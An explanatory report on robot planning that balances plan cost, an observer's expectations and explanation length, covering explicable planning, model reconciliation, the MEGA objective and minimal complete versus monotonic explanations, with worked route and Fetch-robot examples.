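# Planning that trades off plan cost, human expectations and the length of explanations

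## When a robot's best plan surprises the person watching

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions. A planner takes a description of a situation, the actions a machine can perform and a goal, and returns a plan that reaches the goal, ideally at the lowest cost. To a person watching, however, even a correct, low-cost plan can look like a mistake, because they judge it by their own idea of what information the robot has and what it can do.

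Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a bright room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if it has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may well take the least effort. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, point out that a self-driving car may change lanes in sharp, precise moves that suit its sensors and steering but look reckless to a passenger who assumes it has roughly their own driving skill.

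A robot in this position can do what the person expects, even if that is less efficient. It can also keep to its own plan and explain what the person has got wrong, or follow a slightly less efficient plan and give a short explanation. Choosing well means weighing the plan's cost against the person's expectations and the length of the explanation.

### What a planner works with

Most of this research uses classical planning, in which every action has one known outcome. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can perform it) and effects (facts it makes true or false). If add(a) is the set of facts that action a makes true and del(a) is the set it makes false, then performing a in state s produces the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

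A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the final state contains every fact in the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an invalid plan has infinite cost by convention. A plan is optimal if no valid plan costs less, so several plans can be optimal.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, illustrate this with Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. Fetch has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. The preconditions of its "move" action are therefore that the robot is at the starting place, its arm is tucked and its torso is down. The "tuck" action both tucks the arm and lowers the torso. To carry a block across a room, Fetch's optimal plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down.

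### The robot model and the mental model

Somebody who has never read Fetch's manual expects a shorter plan, in which the robot picks up the object, moves and puts it down, so the tuck looks like a wasted step. The robot's plan and the person's expectation are based on different descriptions of the same robot, and the rest of this report depends on distinguishing the two.

The robot model, written Mᴿ, is the robot's own description of the task: the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. The mental model, Mᴴ, is the robot's estimate of the model that the observer believes the robot is using. This is different from a model of the observer. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the latter, in which a rescue robot moves a heavy object out of a hallway because it has a model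 of what its human teammate can lift. The facts and actions in Mᴴ represent what the observer takes to be true, without assuming that people plan in symbols.

Every plan π has two costs, C(π, Mᴿ) in the robot model and C(π, Mᴴ) in the person's mental model. A plan that is optimal in the robot model can be wasteful or impossible in the mental model.

An edit is one true correction to the mental model. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, list the usual kinds: adding or removing a fact in the initial state, a precondition or effect of an action, or a part of the goal. They assume for simplicity that the robot and observer agree about costs, but in the 2017 paper on Fetch, an edit can also correct an action's cost. An explanation is a set of edits, and its length is the number of edits. The robot supplies the facts that the observer would need to arrive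 at the same plan, rather than recounting its own reasoning.

For Fetch, the single edit that moving requires a tucked arm is enough. An observer who learns this will also plan to pick up, tuck, move and put down. They still don't know that the torso has to be lowered, or that tucking lowers it, but they don't need to for this plan. The edit must be true. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner free to make false edits could deceive people.

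### What the basic version assumes

The standard formulation makes some strong assumptions, and anyone who builds such a planner should know where they are likely to fail.

The observer watches the robot but does not act, so the planner does not have to coordinate with them. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) explicitly make this simplification because other work had already dealt with planning around people's actions.

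This approach assumes that the robot knows the person's mental model, which is reasonable in some places. A rescue robot and its commander may start with the same map of a building, as Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati note in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), and the robot can then keep track of what it has discovered since. The assumption is also reasonable in factories, which have settled ways of doing things, but it is harder to justify in homes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic for assistive robots, because nobody wants to spell out their whole mental model for a machine. Its system uses a large language model to predict, from the user's question, where the user's model differs from the robot's.

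The theory depends most on the assumption that the observer can find optimal plans, because it uses "optimal in the mental model" as a stand-in for "unsurprising". An observer who cannot find the best plan may be puzzled by it, or may accept a poor one. In *Explicability?*, a survey of the field, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) found that almost all the related work assumed perfectly rational observers. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanation needs optimal plans at all. Optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which mix discrete steps with continuous change, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

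Another assumption, often unstated, is that a person's expectations stay fixed while the robot acts. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) drops this assumption because a person who has just seen a robot fly will expect it to fly again when flying is useful.

### Three routes, three responses

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. A robot has to cross a site while an observer watches.

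| Route | Cost in the robot model | What the observer believes |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 8 | Blocked |
| Road | 12 | Costs 12 |
| Bridge | 20 | Costs 6 |

The observer would accept that the tunnel costs 8 if they knew it was open. They are also wrong about the cost of a flight of stairs, but the stairs cost more than the road in both models, so this mistake doesn't affect the choice of route. If correcting a cost counts as one edit, the two models are three edits apart, one each for the tunnel, the bridge and the stairs.

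The robot's cheapest plan is the tunnel, at 8. The observer expects the bridge.

Suppose the robot takes the bridge. It has nothing to explain, since the observer would have chosen the bridge too. A plan like this is called explicable, which means that the robot can execute it and that it is optimal, or close to optimal, in the mental model. The drawback is the extra cost, which is the cost of the chosen plan in the robot model minus the cost of the robot's lowest-cost plan, or 20 − 8 = 12 in this case.

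Suppose instead that the robot takes the tunnel and explains why. Telling the observer that the tunnel is open is not enough, because they still believe that the bridge costs 6, which is less than the tunnel's 8. The robot also has to correct the cost of the bridge. The explanation therefore makes two edits to the observer's mental model, and the plan has no extra cost. Correcting the mental model until the robot's plan is optimal in it is called model reconciliation.

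The robot can also take the road and correct only the observer's belief about the cost of the bridge. The observer still believes the tunnel is blocked, so they compare the road at 12 with the bridge at 20 and conclude that the road is the best route. The explanation needs one edit, and taking the road adds 4 to the plan cost. This is a balanced plan, which means that the robot chooses the plan and the explanation together.

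Correcting the observer about the bridge saves the robot 8 units of travel compared with crossing it. Correcting them about the tunnel as well saves another 4. Whether either correction is worth making depends on the penalty for each correction, so the planner needs an objective that measures travel and explanation on the same scale.

When the robot takes the road, the observer wrongly concludes that it was the best available route, even though everything the robot said was true. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a plan can be optimal in the corrected mental model without being optimal for the robot. A commander who only needs to follow what the robot is doing may not mind this misunderstanding, but one who will use the same map to send in a second team probably would.

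### Two methods that grew up separately

The first approach was explicable planning, which Zhang and colleagues described in a paper posted in late 2015 and published in 2017. They treated the observer's mental model as hidden, so they tried to learn its consequences from people's reactions. People watched a plan step by step and labelled each action with the task it seemed to serve, such as collecting a resource or storing it. An action they could not connect with any task counted as inexplicable. If a rover drives to a new location and then straight back, for example, the return trip gets no label. One measure of a plan's explicability was the share of its actions that had a label, and the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the labels for new plans. A fair criticism in the 2018 survey is that people can say what an action is for without having expected it.

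Kulkarni and colleagues used an explicit mental model instead. They measured how much each robot plan differed from the plans the model would produce, and used people's ratings to learn which differences mattered. In their simulated driving tests, people rated the explicable plans above the lowest-cost plans on all 13 problems, though the explicable plans cost more on seven of them. A delivery robot in the same paper made separate trips for a drink and an electronic device. Its lowest-cost plan put both on one tray and risked a spill.

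A plan is explicable if it fits what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects it to do. Researchers call behaviour "legible" if it reveals which goal the robot is pursuing, and "predictable" if it lets the observer anticipate the next steps. An explicable plan can be unpredictable, for instance when several other plans would have fit the observer's expectations equally well.

Model reconciliation followed in January 2017. Earlier work on explaining plans had mostly justified the planner's decisions in terms of the planner's own model, which Chakraborti and colleagues called a "soliloquy". That may satisfy an expert who is debugging the system, but it does little for someone who starts with a different picture of the task. They take an optimal plan π as given and look for an explanation E that makes π optimal in the corrected mental model, Mᴴ + E. Explanations can be designed to establish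 more or less than this, and their length varies accordingly.

Both lines of work came largely out of one laboratory at Arizona State University and shared some authors, but the methods stayed separate. A planner either looked for an explicable plan or explained the plan it had. The plan that people expect may be impossible or have a prohibitively high plan cost, which is why Kulkarni and colleagues use the mental model as a guide without relying on it completely. Explanations take up bandwidth and attention, and a robot in a collapsed building may have little bandwidth while its commander has little attention to spare. Zhang and colleagues had already remarked that a robot would need to explain itself if it had no explicable plan at an acceptable plan cost.

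Chakraborti and colleagues argued in August 2017 that the obvious remedy, planning first and then explaining whatever needs it, misses good solutions in two ways.

The first problem with choosing the lowest-cost plan before considering how to explain it is that the planner can't compromise. In the three-route example, such a planner chooses the tunnel. The shortest explanation for the tunnel has two edits, and by the time the planner looks for an explanation, it can no longer choose the road instead.

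The other loss occurs even if the robot only accepts plans of the lowest cost. Suppose the example also has a ferry that costs 8, and the observer is right about it. The tunnel and the ferry are equally good for the robot, but explaining the ferry takes one edit, which corrects the cost of the bridge, while explaining the tunnel still takes two. A planner that ignores explanation has no reason to prefer the ferry and may pick the tunnel because it found the tunnel first.

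Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati demonstrate the problem on a physical robot in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, the later version of the August 2017 paper. A Fetch robot has to photograph a spot in a damaged building. Its commander has an old map and expects it to take a path that no longer exists. The robot's lowest-cost path runs through passages opened by the collapse, but to justify it the robot must make three edits to the commander's map. The robot can instead report only that the expected path is gone, then take another route that has a higher plan cost because it must clear some rubble. Explicable planning alone cannot produce this second plan, because even the plan closest to the commander's expectations needs an edit to the map. Planning first and explaining afterwards cannot produce it either, because the robot has already committed to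 the lowest-cost path. The paper's algorithm, MEGA, finds it by choosing the plan and the explanation together.

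## Writing the trade-off as a single objective

To choose a plan and an explanation together, MEGA has to score every possible pair on one scale. Chakraborti and colleagues set out the score in 2017 and kept it in the later version of their paper. The planner looks for the plan π and the explanation E that minimize

|E| + α × (C(π, Mᴿ) − C\*(Mᴿ))

where |E| is the number of edits and C\*(Mᴿ) is the cost of the robot's cheapest plan. The part in brackets is therefore the extra cost. The designer chooses the weight α, which is zero or more and sets how many edits one unit of extra cost is worth.

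For each pair, the robot must also be able to carry out π and reach the goal in its own model, and π must be optimal in the edited mental model, Mᴴ + E. The plan need not be optimal in the robot's model, which leaves room for compromise.

The number of edits is a proxy for the bandwidth and attention an explanation takes up. Every edit has the same weight, although a designer could weight each one differently without changing the rest of the formula.

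Dividing the score by α and then adding C\*(Mᴿ), which is the same for every pair, leaves the ranking as it was. For any α above zero, MEGA's objective is therefore equivalent to minimizing

C(π, Mᴿ) + c × |E|, with c = 1/α.

Here c is the amount of plan cost that counts the same as one edit. If plan cost is in minutes and c is 5, the robot will travel up to five minutes longer to avoid one edit. Designers will probably find c easier to judge than α. Chakraborti and colleagues stress that their objective weighs a plan's additional cost and not its total cost, but within a single task both lead to the same choice.

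### Scoring the three routes

In the example of the tunnel, the road and the bridge, the scores are as follows.

| Plan | Edits | Extra cost | Score using α | Score using c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0 | 12 | 12α | 20 |
| Road | 1 | 4 | 1 + 4α | 12 + c |
| Tunnel | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 + 2c |

The road beats the bridge when 1 + 4α is less than 12α, which means α is above 0.125. The tunnel beats the road when 2 is less than 1 + 4α, which means α is above 0.25. The robot therefore takes the bridge when α is below 0.125, the road when α is between 0.125 and 0.25, and the tunnel when α is above 0.25. At each boundary, the two neighbouring options tie.

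The robot's choice changes at c = 8 and c = 4, the amounts of travel that the first and second corrections save. A correction is worth making if c is less than the travel it saves. When c is 5, the bridge scores 20, the road 17 and the tunnel 18, so the robot makes one correction and takes the road.

The weight doesn't have to be precise, since 0.13 and 0.24 lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour changes only when the weight crosses a boundary, and the boundaries are different for each task.

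Chakraborti and colleagues varied α in planner runs published in 2019. In one set of problems, an upgrade lets a Mars rover carry rock and soil samples at the same time. A Martian observer knows only the older, more cautious rover, and expects it to collect samples and send back data before it takes a picture. Fully explaining the rover's lowest-cost plan takes six edits. At low values of α, the rover took some of the unnecessary steps the Martian expected and explained less. Its explanations grew as α increased, and by α = 1 it gave the full explanation for its lowest-cost plan.

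Their later tests on maps of a damaged building give a rough idea of how much edits can reduce plan cost. The average cost was 16 for plans that needed no explanation, 8.5 for balanced plans with one edit, and 5.5 for the robot's lowest-cost plans, which needed an average of 2.5 edits. Taken at face value, the first edit reduced plan cost by 7.5 and each later one by about 2. But the three averages cover different sets of problems (40, 25 and 124 problems, respectively), so they can't be used to set the weight of an edit in the objective.

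### Compromises that no weight selects

In the three-route example, each route is chosen for some value of α because the first correction saves more than the second. Suppose instead that the road costs 16, and the observer knows this. It still needs one edit, but its extra cost is now 8, so its score is 1 + 8α. The road beats the bridge only if α is above 0.25 and beats the tunnel only if α is below 0.125, so the planner never chooses it. As α increases, the planner switches straight from the bridge to the tunnel at α = 1/6.

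The road is still a compromise, as it costs less than the bridge and needs a shorter explanation than the tunnel. But the first correction now saves only 4 units of travel, while the second saves 8. With a fixed weight on each edit, whenever the first correction is worth making, the second is too, so the planner makes both or neither. A weight can select the road only if the road costs at most 14, which is halfway between the tunnel and the bridge, and at exactly 14 it only ties.

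Researchers in multi-objective optimization call an option like this unsupported. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) gives the general result that no choice of weights makes an unsupported option optimal. According to the lecture notes *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), weighted sums also tend to pick extreme solutions, which makes them risky for anyone who doesn't know the shape of the available trade-offs beforehand. A robot's designer rarely knows this, because each new task has its own set of plans and misunderstandings.

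Limiting either the plan cost or the number of edits, and minimizing the other, would select the road. If the robot may make at most one edit, the lowest-cost option is the road, at 16. If the plan may cost at most 16, the option with the fewest edits is also the road. This is known as the ε-constraint method. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) lists it among the usual ways to find every option that no other option beats outright, which a weighted sum cannot do in general.

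The weighted sum is right to reject the road if every edit takes the observer the same effort. If each edit adds 6 to the score, for example, the road scores 22 while the bridge and the tunnel both score 20. But a busy commander may take in one correction easily and struggle with two. Squaring the number of edits is one way to represent this. The tunnel's two edits then count as 4 instead of 2, and the road wins for any α between 0.25 and 0.375. The drawback, as *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) points out, is that nonlinear terms add parameters that somebody has to choose.

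### What extreme weights guarantee

According to Chakraborti and colleagues, α = 0 yields the most explicable plan. The planner then minimizes only the length of the explanation and ignores the plan's cost. Suppose the observer also believes that wading across a ford costs 6, when it would really cost the robot 200. Neither the bridge nor the ford needs any explanation, so both score 0. The published algorithm would avoid choosing the ford, because it rates each version of the mental model by whichever optimal plan costs the robot least. But it could still choose the costlier plan when two different one-edit explanations lead to plans with very different costs. Breaking ties by plan cost, or using a tiny positive α, prevents this.

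The claim also uses "most explicable" in an unusual sense, to mean needing the fewest edits. A plan that costs 7 when the observer expected one that costs 6 is hardly surprising, yet it might take three edits to justify, while a bizarre plan might take only one.

At the other extreme, Chakraborti and colleagues recommend setting α to the total number of differences between the two models. This is meant to guarantee that the robot follows a plan of the lowest possible cost, with the shortest explanation that any such plan allows. They reason that an explanation never needs more edits than there are differences, so shortening it could never make up for the penalty on extra plan cost. The three-route example has three differences, and with α = 3 the bridge scores 36, the road 13 and the tunnel 2, as intended.

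But the guarantee depends on the units of cost. Let D be the number of differences and g the smallest nonzero extra cost a plan can have. The robot's cheapest plan scores at most D, since correcting every difference is enough to justify it. A more expensive plan may need no edits and score as little as α × g. When α equals D, that score is D × g, which is less than D if g is below 1.

If a programmer converts the costs of the three routes from minutes to hours, the extra cost of the bridge falls from 12 to 0.2, and that of the road from 4 to about 0.07. With α still at 3, the bridge scores 0.6, the road 1.2 and the tunnel 2. The robot now takes the bridge only because the units changed.

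Ties are possible even when g is exactly 1. If the observer were right about the stairs and the bridge really cost 9, there would be two differences and α would be 2. The bridge, with an extra cost of 1 and no edits, and the tunnel, with two edits, would both score 2. Any α greater than D/g rules out both problems.

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues require that the costs of all possible edits add up to no more than g, the difference in cost between the robot's lowest-cost plan and the next lowest. If each of the D possible edits has the same cost c, then D × c must be at most g. This condition works whatever units are used for cost, but it still allows ties when the total equals g, so the total should be strictly less than g.

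Because the gap is hard to calculate, they suggest approximating it by the difference between the costs of the cheapest and second-cheapest actions. This can overestimate the gap. If one action costs 3 and another costs 5, the approximation is 2, but a plan that uses the first action twice costs 6, only 1 more than a plan that uses the second action once. Suppose the plan that costs 5 needs one edit, which adds 2, and the plan that costs 6 needs none. The planner compares totals of 7 and 6 and rejects the robot's cheapest plan. When all action costs are whole numbers, a safer rule is to make each edit add less than 1/D, because the costs of two plans that aren't tied differ by at least 1.

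### Letting some surprise remain

MEGA's objective treats explicability as a hard condition, since the plan must be fully optimal in the edited mental model. Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a softer version, in which the observer may still be somewhat surprised after hearing the explanation and the planner pays a penalty for it. The planner minimizes

α × C(π) + β × C(E) + γ × C_IE(π, Mᴴ + E)

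where C(π) is the plan cost, C(E) is the cost of communicating the explanation, and C_IE measures how inexplicable the plan still is in the edited mental model. The designer now has three weights, of which only the ratios matter. Requiring C_IE to be zero brings back the hard version.

Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot whose commander expects it to follow a corridor that is blocked. The robot's lowest-cost route uses a passage that the commander wrongly believes is blocked. Both know that the robot could also clear a route through some rubble at a high cost. Under the soft objective, with a penalty of 50 for each fact communicated, the robot clears the rubble and explains nothing. Under the hard version, it can take the same route but has to tell the commander that the corridor is blocked. They also consider a stricter version, in which the plan must also be optimal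 for the robot. The robot then takes the passage and corrects the commander about both the corridor and the passage.

The soft version adds new options to the three-route example, where the road's cost is again 12. Each edit adds 5 to the objective, and the penalty is the difference between what the observer thinks the plan costs and what they think the best plan costs.

| Plan and explanation | Plan cost | Price of edits | Penalty for surprise | Total |
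|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, no explanation | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Road, no explanation | 12 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Road, bridge cost corrected | 12 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Tunnel, observer told it is open | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Tunnel, both corrections | 8 | 10 | 0 | 18 |

The best choice is now to take the tunnel and mention only that it is open. The observer still thinks the bridge would have been slightly better, by 2 units, and may not notice or care. The hard version excludes this option, so its best choice is the road. If the penalty is more than twice as heavy, the road is also the best choice in the soft version.

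The choice of plan depends on the shape of the penalty as well as its weight. For the rescue example, Sreedharan and colleagues use a penalty that grows exponentially with the difference in cost. With the same weights, the half-explained tunnel then scores about 20.4 and the road with one correction scores 18, so the road is again the better choice. Either kind of penalty rules out taking the tunnel without any explanation, because the observer believes the tunnel is blocked and the plan therefore has infinite cost in the mental model. A designer who is willing to let the robot do something that looks impossible has to assign a finite penalty to that kind of surprise.

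The soft version suits observers who overlook small inefficiencies, and it can make explanations much shorter. However, the designer also has to choose a sensible measure of surprise and weight it against plan cost and explanation length. The hard version has only one weight to set, but it treats a plan that falls short by a trivial amount as no better than an absurd one.

### Setting limits on what the robot gives up

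A weighted sum allows a large enough gain in one quantity to make up for any loss in another. That is reasonable when the loss is a few minutes of travel, but much less so when it is a risk of injury. In *Safe Explicable Planning*, Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024) object that earlier explicable planners combined plan cost and explicability through a single weight, even though the two are on different scales. Such a formula does not limit how far the robot will depart from its own best behaviour to look normal.

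They give the example of a robot arm that hands a box to a person. The person expects the robot to put it down at the nearer of two spots, which is next to a cup. If the cup is empty, knocking it over does no harm. If it is full of water, the spill could cause an electric shock, so the robot should use the other spot. The person may not be able to see whether the cup is full, so a planner that puts too much weight on the person's expectations would choose the nearer spot in both cases.

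Hanni and colleagues replace the weight with a limit. They use Markov decision processes, in which actions can have uncertain outcomes and the robot follows a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. A policy's return is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards usually counting for less. Among the policies whose return in the robot model is at least δ times the best possible, the planner looks for those with the highest return in the mental model. The designer sets δ above 0 and at most 1. The limit must hold from every state, so the robot stays within it however the task unfolds. There may be no single best policy, because one policy can have a higher return in the mental model than another from some states and a lower return from others.

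This rule can't be applied directly when the only rewards are costs, because returns are then negative. In the three-route example, the best return is −8, so with δ = 0.5 a policy would need a return of at least −4, which no policy can achieve. A limit such as "at most twice the cost of the cheapest plan" avoids the problem. In the example, it allows plans that cost up to 16, which rules out the bridge. The robot then takes the road, because the observer finds it less strange than driving into a tunnel they think is blocked. This holds even if the road costs 16, in which case no weight in MEGA's objective could make the robot choose it. But safe explicable planning doesn't include explanations, so the observer isn't told why the robot didn't use the bridge.

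The method also assumes that unsafe behaviour shows up as a low return. Hanni, Zhang and Montaño (2025) separate safety from return in a version for robots that learn their policies, with one limit on how much task performance the robot may give up and others on safety. Adding limits makes it more likely that no policy meets them all. Optimising a weighted sum always gives a result if the task has a solution, though the result may be poor.

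A planner that can explain itself can always find a solution if it limits plan cost and minimizes the number of edits, provided that the limit is no lower than the cost of the robot's cheapest plan. In the worst case, the robot follows that plan and corrects every difference between the models. If the planner limits the number of edits instead, there may be no solution. In the damaged building, for example, a limit of zero edits would have left Fetch with no acceptable plan.

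## Choosing how much an explanation must establish

MEGA's objective penalizes every edit, so the planner leaves out any edit it can. Which ones it can leave out depends on what the explanation has to achieve. In their 2017 paper on Fetch, Chakraborti and colleagues counted a set of edits as an explanation if it brought the plan closer to optimal in the mental model. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) requires the edits to make the plan fully optimal. Both papers compare explanations by the same four requirements.

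An explanation E of a plan π is complete if π is optimal in the edited mental model, so that the observer can't think of a better plan. In symbols, C(π, Mᴴ + E) = C\*(Mᴴ + E). An explanation is concise if it has few edits.

An explanation E is monotonic if it stays complete whatever other true facts the observer learns. That is, C(π, Mᴴ + F) = C\*(Mᴴ + F) for every set of true edits F that contains E. Since F can be E itself, every monotonic explanation is also complete. The fourth requirement, computability, is how easily the planner can find the explanation.

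### Why Fetch tucks its arm

Besides "tuck", which tucks the arm and lowers the torso, Fetch has a "crouch" action that only lowers the torso. The observer is missing three facts:

- moving requires a tucked arm (the arm rule)
- moving requires a lowered torso (the torso rule)
- tucking the arm also lowers the torso (the tuck effect).

If every action costs 1, the robot's plan to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down costs 4. The table compares this plan with the lowest-cost plan the observer can think of after each possible explanation.

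| Edits the observer has received | Cheapest plan in the mental model | Robot's plan in the mental model | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | No |
| Arm rule | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Torso rule | 4 | Impossible | No |
| Tuck effect | 3 | 4 | No |
| Arm rule, torso rule | 5 | Impossible | No |
| Arm rule, tuck effect | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Torso rule, tuck effect | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| All three | 4 | 4 | Yes |

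The arm rule is enough on its own, so it is the minimally complete explanation (MCE), the shortest one after which the plan is optimal in the mental model.

Suppose the robot gives this explanation, and the observer later reads in the manual that Fetch has to lower its torso before it moves. The observer still thinks that tucking affects only the arm, so they believe the torso is still up after the tuck and the robot can't move. They would add a crouch, making the plan five steps long. The robot's plan made sense to them before and now looks impossible, although everything they have learned is true.

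A minimally monotonic explanation (MME) prevents this. It is the shortest explanation after which the plan stays optimal no matter which further true edits the observer learns. Sreedharan and colleagues give the torso rule and the tuck effect as the MME for Fetch. The observer then knows that the torso must be down and that tucking lowers it. The only fact left to learn is the arm rule, which gives another reason to tuck.

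Two simpler kinds of explanation need no search. A plan patch explanation corrects the observer's mistakes about the actions in the plan, and a model patch explanation corrects every difference between the models. For Fetch, both consist of the same three edits, because all the mistakes are about moving and tucking. They differ in the example of the tunnel, the road and the bridge. From a plan patch explanation for the tunnel, the observer learns at most that the tunnel is open, and still prefers the bridge, which they think costs 6. Sreedharan and colleagues mention in their book that, for a user study, the researchers also corrected mistakes about the actions in one plan the observer might have expected.

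The next table follows the 2021 paper's comparison and adds the length of each explanation for Fetch. "No" means the property is not guaranteed. The approximate MCE comes from a search that replaces the test for optimality with quicker checks.

| Kind of explanation | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute | Edits for Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
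| Model patch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| MCE | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain | 1 |
| MME | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | 2 |
| Approximate MCE | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |

### Equally short explanations can differ

Fetch has a second MME, which consists of the arm rule and the tuck effect. It has two edits, like the published MME, and learning the torso rule afterwards does not invalidate it. It also contains the MCE, which the published MME does not. A robot that has already given the arm rule should therefore add the tuck effect if the explanation must remain valid. Giving the published MME instead would bring the total to three edits.

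There can also be several MCEs when several facts support the same step and the observer needs only one of them. For example, if the observer already knew that tucking lowers the torso, either rule would justify the tuck by itself. A planner that counts edits scores all MCEs equally, although people may prefer one to another.

The choice can affect how safely an observer operates the robot. An observer who has heard the published MME thinks crouching would have worked as well as tucking, since both lower the torso at the same cost. The explanation still counts as complete because an optimal plan may tie with others. But if this person later drives Fetch, they may lower the torso and leave the arm untucked, and the robot may topple over. Someone who has heard the arm rule and the tuck effect would tuck the arm.

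### What the plan has to beat

Even if the robot's plan is better than anything the observer thought possible, showing that it can work may not be enough, because the same edit can make other plans look possible too. Suppose the observer knows what the bridge really costs and expects the robot to take the road, at 12. The robot plans to take the tunnel, which costs 8, but the observer believes that a locked gate blocks the way to it. Behind the gate there is also a service path, which the observer thinks costs 5 but really costs 15. When the robot tells them that the gate is open, they accept that it can use the tunnel, but then wonder why it isn't taking the service path. The robot also has to correct their estimate of the path's cost.

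The robot can explain less if the observer says which alternatives they had in mind. The explanation then only has to show that the plan is at least as good as those alternatives, as Sreedharan and colleagues describe in their book. If the observer in the original example asks why the robot is taking the tunnel and not the road, the robot only has to say that the tunnel is open, because the tunnel has a plan cost of 8 and the road has a plan cost of 12. If the observer then asks about the bridge, the robot has to make a second edit. This approach saves edits if people have only one or two alternatives in mind, but it may take several rounds of questions.

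Monotonicity is a stronger requirement than completeness, and it conflicts with balanced plans. If the observer eventually learns every difference between the models, the mental model becomes the same as the robot model. A plan that is still optimal at that point must be optimal for the robot, so no plan that costs more than the robot's optimal plan has a monotonic explanation. For example, the road is optimal for an observer who has learned only what the bridge costs, but not for one who also learns that the tunnel is open.

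A designer who requires monotonic explanations therefore limits the planner to plans with the lowest cost. When several plans tie, as the tunnel and the ferry do, the planner can still pick the one that is easiest to explain.

### Finding an explanation that lasts

To find an MCE, the planner starts from the mental model and adds edits until the plan is optimal, much as MEGA does before it has chosen a plan. The search for an MME starts from the robot model, in which the plan is already optimal, and looks for the largest set of edits the robot can safely withhold, trying single edits first and then larger sets. A set is safe to withhold if the plan stays optimal whether the observer later learns none, some or all of the edits in it. The edits outside the largest safe set are the MME.

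Fetch can safely withhold either the arm rule or the torso rule, but not the tuck effect, because an observer who knows both rules would expect a separate crouch. The search can then discard every larger set that includes the tuck effect, which leaves only the pair of rules to try. Withholding both rules fails because an observer who knows neither sees no reason to tuck. The robot can therefore withhold only one edit, and the MME contains the other two. The search has tested five of the eight possible versions of the mental model.

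The search can discard, for example, the version in which the observer knows only the arm rule. The plan is optimal in that version but would stop being optimal if the observer also learned the torso rule. An implementer should check for failed sets again when a version comes off the queue, because the search may have queued that version before the smaller set failed.

Sreedharan and colleagues ran both searches on four problems in each of three standard test domains, which involve stacking blocks (Blocksworld), exploring a planet (Rover) and delivering packages (Logistics). They made the mental models by deleting preconditions and effects at random.

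| Domain | Differences between models | Edits in MCE | Edits in MME | Seconds to find MCE | Seconds to find MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 9–14 |

In Rover, explaining one or two of the ten differences was enough, while in Logistics the robot had to explain almost every difference. The plan patch explanations were often much longer than necessary. In three of the Rover problems, they included all ten differences when two would have been enough.

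The paper gives the rule of thumb that an MME is longer than an MCE, but its results show this only in Blocksworld. In the other eight problems, the two were the same length. An MME as short as an MCE is itself an MCE, so a lasting explanation would have needed no extra edits in those problems.

However, an MME could take far longer to compute than an MCE. In Rover, the search took about 20 times as long on three problems and almost 300 times as long on the fourth. In Logistics, the MME search was faster than the MCE search because withholding almost any single edit made the plan suboptimal, so it soon ran out of sets to try. In general, the MME search is quick when the robot has to explain nearly everything, and the MCE search is quick when it has to explain very little.

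These figures first appeared in the 2017 paper, so the run times are now mainly of historical interest. A more lasting problem is that run time grows quickly with the number of differences between the models. In a separate set of four Blocksworld problems, finding an MCE took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, but two of the problems took nearly two hours with ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that finding a minimal explanation is hard in the worst case. *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) reports that most methods still search blindly, trying all the shorter explanations before any longer one.

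The slowest step is checking whether the plan is optimal, since the planner has to solve a new planning problem for each version of the mental model. The search for an approximate MCE makes three quicker checks instead:

1. The plan must work in the edited mental model.
2. The plan must have become cheaper there than it was before the explanation, or the plan the observer expected must no longer work.
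3. Every action must achieve something that a later action or the goal needs.

If every action has a cost, an optimal plan passes the third check, because removing an idle action would lower the plan's cost. But a plan can pass all three checks without being optimal.

The checks lead to the correct MCE for Fetch but not for the tunnel. Once the observer learns that the tunnel is open, the plan works, its cost in the mental model has fallen from infinity to 8, and driving through the tunnel reaches the goal. The search therefore stops, even though the observer still thinks the bridge costs only 6. The soft objective adds a penalty for the remaining surprise, but the approximate search gives no sign that anything is missing.

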